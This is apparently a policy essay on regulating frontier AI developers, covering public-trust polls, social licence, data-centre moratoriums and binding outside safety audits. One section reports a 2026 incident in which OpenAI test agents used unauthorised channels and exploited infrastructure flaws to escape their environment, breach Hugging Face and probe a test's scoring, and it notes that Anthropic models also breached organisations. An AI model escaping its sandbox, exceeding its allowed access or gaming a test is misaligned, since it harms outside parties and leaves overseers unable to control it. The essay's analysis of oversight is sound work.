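Americans' trust in AI companies is low. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. A Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026 found that 73% thought AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*. These results concern companies in general, so a regulator can't use them to compare trust in OpenAI and Anthropic.

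Americans have little more trust in their government. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults on 13–15 May, in which two-thirds thought government policy probably or certainly wouldn't ensure appropriate use. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that 63% of 1,005 registered voters surveyed in January lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. The EU has a better reputation as a regulator. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

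Two-thirds of Americans thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. But 49% trusted neither party to handle AI. Opinions of the president's handling of AI were also sharply partisan, with 92% of Democrats disapproving and 80% of MAGA Republicans approving. An American regulator would start with public support for its task, but many people might judge its findings by which party was in power.

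### How wording changes the result

In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. The October poll asked whether AI was good or bad for society. Gallup and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) also let people answer that the good and harm were equal, and got very different results.

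| Poll | Sample | Subject | Negative | Equal | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,397 adults, 19–23 March 2026 | Daily life | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 2,545 adults, 9–13 October 2026 | Society | 57% | Not offered | 42% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 people, June–July 2026 | The US over the next 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Gallup | US adults, 2026 | Society | 39% | 52% | 9% |

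A politician could truthfully claim that a majority of Americans think AI is bad for society, or that most don't think it does more harm than good. The survey questions cover different subjects, so the middle option probably explains only part of the gap between the results.

People can also agree with statements that seem to conflict. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. Since these add up to 121.2%, at least 21.2% must have agreed with both.

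A regulator can learn more by asking the same survey question repeatedly than by comparing answers to different questions. The share of Gallup respondents who said AI does "more harm than good" rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 44% to 55%. Some of that increase may have come from undecided people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%.

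People can want AI to slow down without wanting it to stop. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September in which very few people wanted to stop AI completely and most thought the US needed it to compete.

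### The social licence

Low trust gives a regulator influence only if it changes how a company behaves. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton tried to find out when this happens in *Social License and Environment Protection* (2002), a draft of *Social license and environmental protection* (2004). They say a company needs three licences. The legal licence is its permits and the rules it must obey. The economic licence is what customers, lenders and shareholders demand. The social licence is what neighbours, campaigners and the wider public will accept, whatever the law allows. Nobody can enforce the social licence directly, so people who are angry with a company lobby for stricter rules or organise a boycott.

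The evidence comes from about 70 interviews concerning 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Nine North American mills had discharges that could be compared with their permits, and on average they released little more than a third of the water pollution allowed. One mill spent $13 million on odour controls that no law required, because its neighbours kept complaining.

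Social pressure also changed the law. After scientists found dioxin, a toxic by-product of bleaching, in shellfish near mills in British Columbia in 1988, Greenpeace staged protests and later organised a German boycott of chlorine-bleached paper. The province tightened its rules, and between 1991 and 1998 the highest discharge of chlorinated compounds from any mill there fell from 6 kilograms per ton of pulp to about 0.7.

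The pressure was weaker when people couldn't detect the harm, when a town depended on the mill for jobs, or when customers cared mainly about price. One Canadian mill lost money after investing in chlorine-free pulp because buyers wouldn't pay extra for it. Boycotts worked best when the harm was in the product itself, as with dioxin in nappies and coffee filters. By that reasoning, an attack that AI agents carry out during a private test would upset customers less than a fault in the model they use, because the attack, like pollution from a factory, isn't in the product.

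Gunningham and colleagues couldn't measure the social pressure on each mill, and they chose some of the mills for their reputations, so the study shows how a social licence can work but not how large its effect usually is. Later research found limits to that effect. In *Motivating Management*, a study of electroplating and chemical firms, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham found that sustained inspection and enforcement still mattered a great deal. As its title indicates, *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) presents trucking as an industry where social pressure wasn't enough. *The Social Licence as a Form of Regulation* argues that such pressure is unlikely to push small and medium-sized firms beyond what the law requires. OpenAI is famous enough to worry about its reputation, but a little-known start-up with a dangerous biology model may not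 be.

### What changed after the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared infrastructure to reach the internet.

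The public account changed over the next five weeks. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers to a cybersecurity test and had no malicious intent. METR, which reviewed the incident with Redwood Research, later concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI also disclosed that it had missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). But it had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7–13 July (Fortune, 2026), so their review didn't test OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings.

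Politicians and officials reacted strongly. Lawmakers proposed new controls, the FTC demanded documents, and California sued. OpenAI paused some training and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers as a whole seem to have reacted much less, since OpenAI's annualised revenue reportedly grew by 70% in the third quarter, which began less than two weeks before the attack.

OpenAI may still have lost customers because of the attack, and its revenue might have grown faster without it. Sales of GPT-6 Astra, which began in September, could have hidden any losses, and businesses may have been unable to leave until their contracts expired. Revenue also doesn't show how many individual users cancelled or joined. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic wouldn't settle the question, because Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three organisations during tests.

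The pauses also don't prove that lost trust made OpenAI more careful. Its engineers had good technical reasons to fix their isolation systems even if nobody outside had known about the attack, and its lawyers had reason to worry about lawsuits. Opinion polls don't help much either. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If both polls had a margin of error of 3 points, the margin for the change between them is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

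Americans' use of AI has grown without a rise in trust. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans using AI for research rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who trusted its information most or almost all of the time stayed at about a fifth. Regulators probably can't rely on bad publicity alone to drive customers away.

### Local opposition to data centres

Neighbours can act more directly on their distrust, because a developer can't build without permits. In the October poll, 66% of Americans opposed new data centres in the US and 72% opposed one in their own community. Quinnipiac had found 65% against a local AI data centre in March, but it asked a slightly different question, so the two figures don't show that opposition grew.

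Councils can refuse to rezone land, or they can stop accepting applications. In February 2026 the council of San Marcos, Texas, rejected a rezoning request for a 200-megawatt data centre, and Tulsa later adopted a temporary moratorium, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects*. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* reports that more than 30 local governments in North Carolina have paused new projects for several months to a year. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction.

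States have acted too. New York's governor signed an order on 14 July that denies permits to very large AI data centres until July 2027 unless they pass an environmental and economic review. Details of the order and the first-quarter figures below come from EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*. The second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), and the figures for local bans come from Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

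| Measure | Count | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that opponents blocked or delayed | 75 | First quarter of 2026 |
| Projects that opponents blocked or delayed | 45, worth $68 billion | Second quarter of 2026 |
| States with proposals for a statewide moratorium | 14 | Early 2026 |
| Local bans | More than 300 | By October 2026 |
| Projects that local bans delayed | 3, totalling 2.3 gigawatts | By October 2026 |

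The first two rows come from Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition. Its totals are much higher than the figure in the last row, probably because it counts every kind of opposition, including lawsuits and rejected rezoning requests, while the last row covers only delays from bans. Many councils may also have banned data centres before anyone had proposed one there.

The 2.3 gigawatts equal about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that the industry expects to bring online in 2027. That comparison leaves out projects that companies never proposed because of a ban, but it also leaves out those that moved to a more permissive county. Two North Carolina legislators who oppose the bans argue that the data centres will go to Virginia or overseas. If they are right, local opposition changes where developers build much more than how much compute they have.

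### The Texas pause

Texas, where OpenAI trained Astra, had been one of the states friendliest to data centres. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit data centres seeking a connection and to approve none of them until the audits were finished (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). His stated reasons were affordable electricity, a reliable grid, water supplies and residents' quality of life.

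The number of applications explains the worry about the grid. Developers had applied to connect more than 1,800 projects with a total demand of 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The state's record peak demand was 91 gigawatts (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). Developers will probably never build many of these projects, because a company can apply for several sites and then choose one.

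Applicants must disclose their financing, expected power and water use, measures to protect neighbours, and ultimate owners, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT also postponed a study of how much power it could give the first group of applicants. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that when the commission earlier surveyed 377 data-centre companies about water and power, only 28 (7%) replied. Companies have a much stronger reason to answer when they can't get electricity without doing so.

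The pause covers less than the number of applications suggests. It doesn't apply outside ERCOT's territory, for example in El Paso, or to data centres that generate all their own power. It could delay about 300 large data centres, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* describes on-site gas generators as a way around the pause, though these could leave neighbours with more pollution. The industry's trade association welcomed the audit, while the state's agriculture commissioner called the order "all hat and no cattle". Cobler (2026), in *Data center audit lacks specifics*, reported that observers doubted it would do much to curb growth.

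None of the required disclosures covers how AI models behave. A developer could meet Texas's requirements by paying for power lines and recycling water, without changing its model or safeguards. Some pulp mills similarly offered their neighbours better drinking water in return for accepting pollution.

Polls give little evidence about whether people who oppose local data centres would demand safer models. Quinnipiac offered these opponents three possible reasons, none of them about safety, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. A safety regulator can use planning records to learn who is building large data centres, but it shouldn't assume that protesters share its aims.

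### What a regulator can publish

People living near pulp mills could smell the pollution, but a developer's customers can't tell that its agents have escaped from a test. Publishing incident reports would help inform them. The EU and California already require developers to report serious incidents to officials, but a confidential report has little effect on a company's reputation. A public summary could describe what happened, who was harmed, when the developer first had warning, and what it changed. The regulator could withhold details that would help attackers.

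Publicity can also discourage developers from disclosing faults. Consider again a developer that faces a $100 million penalty for a hidden fault and a 20% chance of discovery. Suppose publicity would cost it another $30 million whether it disclosed the fault or was caught. Hiding the fault then has an expected cost of 0.2 × $130 million = $26 million, so the developer would hide it even if there were no penalty for disclosure. If the chance of discovery rises to 50%, hiding costs $65 million on average, and disclosing for $30 million is better. A regulator with few inspectors could publish only industry totals for the minor faults that developers volunteer, and name developers that conceal theirs.

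Published audits would let customers check what developers say about their own conduct. The regulator, not the developer, should decide what period an audit covers and what questions the auditor must answer. An auditor of the Hugging Face attack, for example, should have been free to investigate the weeks before 7 July.

Score cards and labels make such findings easier to use. British Columbia published a list of mills' environmental records and violations, and one manager found it effective because the public was less forgiving than the agencies. Indonesia rated factories by colour, from gold for the best to black for the worst. A label on an AI model should give the version, the date and the tests behind it, because a developer may replace the model within weeks. It should also cover only what was tested, or customers may take a good cybersecurity result as proof that a model is safe in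 every way.

Naming an offender needs the most care, because a correction may not win back customers who have already left. The regulator should first establish the violation, show the evidence to the developer and publish the developer's reply. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows the danger of an official label that a court later finds retaliatory.

### Informing people without manufacturing distrust

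Critics could fairly object that officials should not make people distrust a lawful company. A regulator could do that without publishing anything false, by releasing every embarrassing incident and none of the successful tests. It could also mislead people with raw totals. For example, California's allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times means little without the number of tests. A developer that looks harder for problems will find more of them, so ranking developers by incident count would penalize thorough testing.

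The objection is a good reason to limit what officials may publish, but not to keep the public uninformed. A regulator should decide in advance which facts it will release, use the same measures for every developer, and publish the results on fixed dates, whether they are good or bad. It should report the number of tests alongside the failures and show which problems developers disclosed themselves. The published results could then raise trust as well as lower it. Since so many Americans doubt their government's ability to regulate AI, the regulator should also publish enough of its evidence for outside researchers to check its conclusions.

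The same principle applies to data centres. An official who is worried about Astra's behaviour shouldn't exaggerate a data centre's water use to stop the project. The council should refuse a project that would drain the town's wells, even if the model is safe. An official who has evidence that the model is dangerous should publish it.

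## A worked choice: making outside safety audits binding

OpenAI decided which days of the Hugging Face attack METR and Redwood would examine, and it could have refused an outside review. Suppose Congress wants to remove that choice and require every developer able to build a frontier model to accept an independent safety audit each year, covering internal use as well as public release.

This example assumes that a developer is "able" if it has trained a model close to the best available, or has the money and chips to do so within a year. It also assumes that the audit checks whether the developer follows its safety policy and whether the policy is good enough. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from a Washington advocacy group, calls these compliance and adequacy.

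### Which developers the rule would cover

The table applies three possible triggers to eight developers. "Assumed" means the answer is very likely but is inferred from the company's size rather than a published figure.

| Developer | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | AI research spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Assumed, from the size of the Astra run | Yes | Assumed |
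| Google | Assumed | Yes | Assumed |
| Anthropic | Assumed | Yes | Assumed |
| Meta | Assumed | Yes | Assumed |
| SpaceXAI | Yes | Yes, counting SpaceX | Assumed |
| Alibaba | Unknown | Yes | Assumed |
| DeepSeek | Not V3; later models unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | No sales by April 2025 | Possible |

The compute trigger covers the leading American companies. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, reports that SpaceXAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. But the trigger can miss developers that get good results from fewer chips. At the speed the European Commission uses in its examples, the 2,048 chips DeepSeek reported using for V3 would take about three years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

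Maldonado also worries that the threshold could cover too many models. She cites a projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. This is less of a problem if the rule requires audits of developers, because one company can release many models.

A revenue threshold alone would cover every large supermarket chain, so California, New York and Illinois combine it with a compute threshold. That combination misses companies without sales, such as Safe Superintelligence. A spending threshold would cover them once they spent enough, but it would also cover a wealthy company whose expensive research had produced only mediocre models.

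ARI would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. At half an H100's maximum speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, or $112 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The spending condition therefore excludes almost no developer that meets the compute condition today. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, the same run will cost about $57 million in two years, and the spending condition will begin to exclude smaller developers that are probably behind the frontier.

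The best trigger for this aim is meeting both of ARI's conditions or spending more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. It covers the five American companies, probably Alibaba, and Safe Superintelligence if it spends enough. Auditing a rich company with mediocre models is a tolerable mistake, but the regulator also needs the power to designate developers based on test results, to avoid the unacceptable mistake of missing a very capable model from an efficient developer.

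### What Illinois already requires

The developer is the obvious party to bind, because regulators know who these companies are and an auditor can't work without their records. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, already takes this approach. From 2028, it requires a developer with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year.

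Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid note-taking or insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit is narrower than Congress's aim in this example. It checks whether the developer has published and followed a safety framework and assesses the developer's internal controls, but it doesn't judge whether the framework is strict enough. It also doesn't cover the developer's separate duty to report incidents. Even state officials may see only a redacted report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) still describes the law as a significant change, because developers will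 have to show that their safety processes work, not just describe them.

A federal law could copy Illinois's rules on access and payment, and add minimum standards for the frameworks. Without those minimum standards, a developer could pass the audit by setting itself an easy standard.

### What a refusal would cost

A fine is the simplest lever, if it is large enough. Consider Anthropic, which had $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $3.69 billion a month. Assume that refusing an audit lets it release a model a month earlier, that the model raises revenue by 10%, and that half of the extra revenue remains after the cost of running it. The gain from refusing is:

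$3.69 billion × 0.10 × 0.5 ≈ $184 million

The next table compares this with the maximum penalties, assuming a full year's revenue of $44.3 billion.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time Anthropic takes to earn it | Compared with the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 12 minutes | 0.5% |
| Illinois's SB 315, first violation | $1 million | 12 minutes | 0.5% |
| Illinois's SB 315, later violations | $3 million each | 36 minutes | 1.6% |
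| EU AI Act | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher: $1.33 billion here | 11 days | 7 times |

New York's penalties match Illinois's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In all three states only the attorney general can collect them. The AI Act doesn't require an independent annual audit, but the Commission can impose the fine on a developer that refuses to let it evaluate a model.

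The American fines alone are far too small to deter a company from refusing an audit. If Anthropic missed ten annual audits, it would owe Illinois at most $28 million, which it earns in less than six hours. SB 315 also forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, except that the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Supporters could reply that a public refusal would hurt Anthropic more than the fine, because the company would have to explain itself to customers and shareholders. That is plausible for Anthropic but less so for a company with few of either.

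The EU's fine is large enough in this example, but it is based on the previous year's turnover, so it can be too small when a company grows this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was $2.5 billion. Even if the last quarter doubled that total to $5 billion, the maximum fine in 2026 would be $150 million, less than the assumed gain.

Congress could instead charge a daily fine based on current revenue. In the example, each day of early release is worth 5% of a day's revenue, so a fine of 10% would remove the gain and leave some margin for error. For Anthropic, this would be about $12 million a day. But if the new model raised revenue by more than 20%, refusing would be profitable again. Developers without sales would need a fixed minimum fine.

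Congress could also limit the liability of developers that pass an audit. A separate bill introduced in February, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Making this kind of protection depend on passing an audit would give developers a better reason to accept one.

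### How developers would probably respond

Most of the large American developers would probably comply with an audit like Illinois's. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, according to the Daily Herald. They would have more reason to resist an auditor who could call their safety standards inadequate, since such a finding might delay a release.

Some developers might restructure to avoid the requirement. Splitting into subsidiaries wouldn't work, because SB 315 counts the revenue of companies under common control. But a developer could still pay a separately owned company to do its research, so the federal spending test should include work done on a developer's behalf. SB 315 also counts fine-tuning towards a model's compute but doesn't mention the teacher models used in distillation. The federal compute test should count both.

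Relocation is less likely. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever its offices are. Under a federal law with the same reach, a developer could escape the audit only by giving up its American customers. Losing them would matter much more to OpenAI than to a Chinese developer that sells mostly at home.

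Developers are likely to sue if the audits have real consequences. A developer might argue that making it publish its risk assessments violates its freedom of speech. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's SB 315 to securities law because it requires disclosure without letting the state decide which models are good or bad. An audit of whether safeguards are adequate would be somewhat harder to defend on those grounds, because it would apply an official standard for which safeguards are good enough. Congress could reduce the legal risk by writing the main standards into the law and letting developers appeal.

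Developers would also lobby over federal pre-emption, where a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Illinois passed SB 315 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A weak federal law could displace SB 315 and end its audit requirement before the first audit took place. ARI wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. SB 315 already allows for this, because a developer can comply with it by obeying a federal law with equivalent audits and incident reporting. Companies can fairly complain about dealing with several regulators, but that doesn't justify removing the audit.

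### When to restrict sales or cloud service

If fines fail, the next penalty to try depends on what the developer needs. A ban on new releases would hurt OpenAI but not a company with no products. Such a company may also have little revenue to fine, so restricting its access to chips may be the only effective penalty.

The periods below are a suggestion, and Congress would have to authorise each step.

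| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| Audit is overdue | Written order; daily fine after 30 days |
| Refusal continues for 90 days | Court order against new releases in the US |
| Developer has no sales, or hides a large training run | Court order for the data-centre operator to suspend training, but not services to customers |
| Evidence of imminent severe harm | Immediate temporary halt |

For emergencies, ARI proposes orders that expire after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. It claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria. If so, published grounds and a right to appeal would be better than current practice, even for developers. The suspension of training, like reporting duties, should also apply to developers that run their own data centres.

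### Finding independent auditors

ARI argues that no healthy market for independent verifiers exists yet, and wants government examiners to do the work at first. Its plan later brings in private verifiers and eventually requires two examinations of each developer in each of five risk areas. With eight developers, that would be 80 examinations per round. Existing testing organisations would struggle to do that many, particularly if examiners also needed security clearance or long periods on site.

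California is trying to build a profession of AI auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of independent verification organisations from 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state must also open a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). After that, unregistered auditors can't perform covered audits, and officials can remove auditors from the registry if they break the rules.

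The registry opens a year after Illinois's first audits are due. It may also have little effect on frontier developers at first. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 version of the bill defined a covered audit as one that a state law requires, and SB 53 doesn't require any. The final law also has weaker independence rules than an earlier version, which barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of completing its audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while taking part in the audit.

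An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee for this year's audit is fixed. The regulator should therefore choose the auditor and pay it from a fund that all covered developers pay into. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering SB 315, so it could collect audit fees in much the same way. Auditors should also have to wait a year before joining a company they have audited.

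The White House Accord on Super Intelligence might give auditors some experience before a law takes effect. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to have technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

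*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. The summary is fair, because a company could choose a lenient auditor or leave the accord. Still, a company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't get one could face a consumer-deception case. Officials could also compare the first audits to see which methods find real problems. The accord is useful as a trial, but it doesn't meet the aim of making refusal impossible or at least very expensive.

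### When to review the rule

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing thresholds to suit a policy's goal, and being ready to change what is measured as well as the cutoff. For this rule, the regulator should review the list of covered developers and the compute threshold every six months, compare the fines with developers' revenue every year, and examine the whole system after the second round of audits. ARI's proposed law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which seems a sensible limit.

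These observations would show that the rule was failing (the numbers are judgements):

- A developer outside the rule releases a model that matches a covered developer's best model in independent tests.
- Auditors find no serious faults for two years, while employees or government testers find several.
- A developer pays fines for more than three months without admitting an auditor.
- More than a quarter of audits are late because no qualified auditor is available.
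- An auditor gets more than a fifth of its income from other work for a company it audits.

### If the aim were to slow all frontier training

A developer can pass every audit and still train as fast as its chips allow. If the aim were to slow frontier training everywhere, most of the choices would change.

| Choice | Requiring audits | Slowing all frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Compute and spending, with designation | Compute, at a much lower and falling threshold |
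| Bound party | Developers | Developers, data-centre operators and governments |
| Main lever | Daily fines, then sales | Access to chips |
| Countries needed | United States | At least the United States and China |
| Inspectors' main task | Check safety standards and practice | Find and count chips, and check their use |

The threshold would have to be lower because small runs become more powerful as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²³ in just over six years at the slow rate, or about 20 months at the fast one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would already prohibit more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models.

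That proposal would also restrict research on algorithms, and some evidence suggests it would need to. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculated how many known innovations researchers could still have discovered under various limits on compute, and concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. An audit law, by contrast, doesn't need to control what researchers may study.

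Slowing only American developers could backfire. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If both race, the modeled chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. A domestic limit on monthly risk raises it to 97%, because the leader slows late in development, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. Some domestic rules do better. Limiting capability research to 5% of the leader's compute throughout, while giving 25% to safety research, lowers the chance to 41%. These percentages depend on assumed risks and are not forecasts.

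Gan then asks how long both countries could keep an agreement to pause. The follower learns from the leader, but this helps less as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme would be faster the later it started. After two years of pausing, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

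If *w* is the number of months available to respond to cheating, and *m* the rate at which monitoring would detect it each month, Gan's example requires:

0.383 / w ≤ m ≤ 0.0556

The lower limit is the monitoring needed to make cheating unattractive, and the upper limit is the most monitoring both countries would pay for. They meet when *w* is 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also carry out the same verified safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the agreement can't begin at the original monitoring cost.

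Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so 18.9 months is not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. With the scenario's own, much higher risks of catastrophe, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The minimum monitoring would also have only about a 32% chance of detecting a secret advance in time. Governments that wanted more certainty would need more inspections from the start, and still more as their stocks of chips grew.
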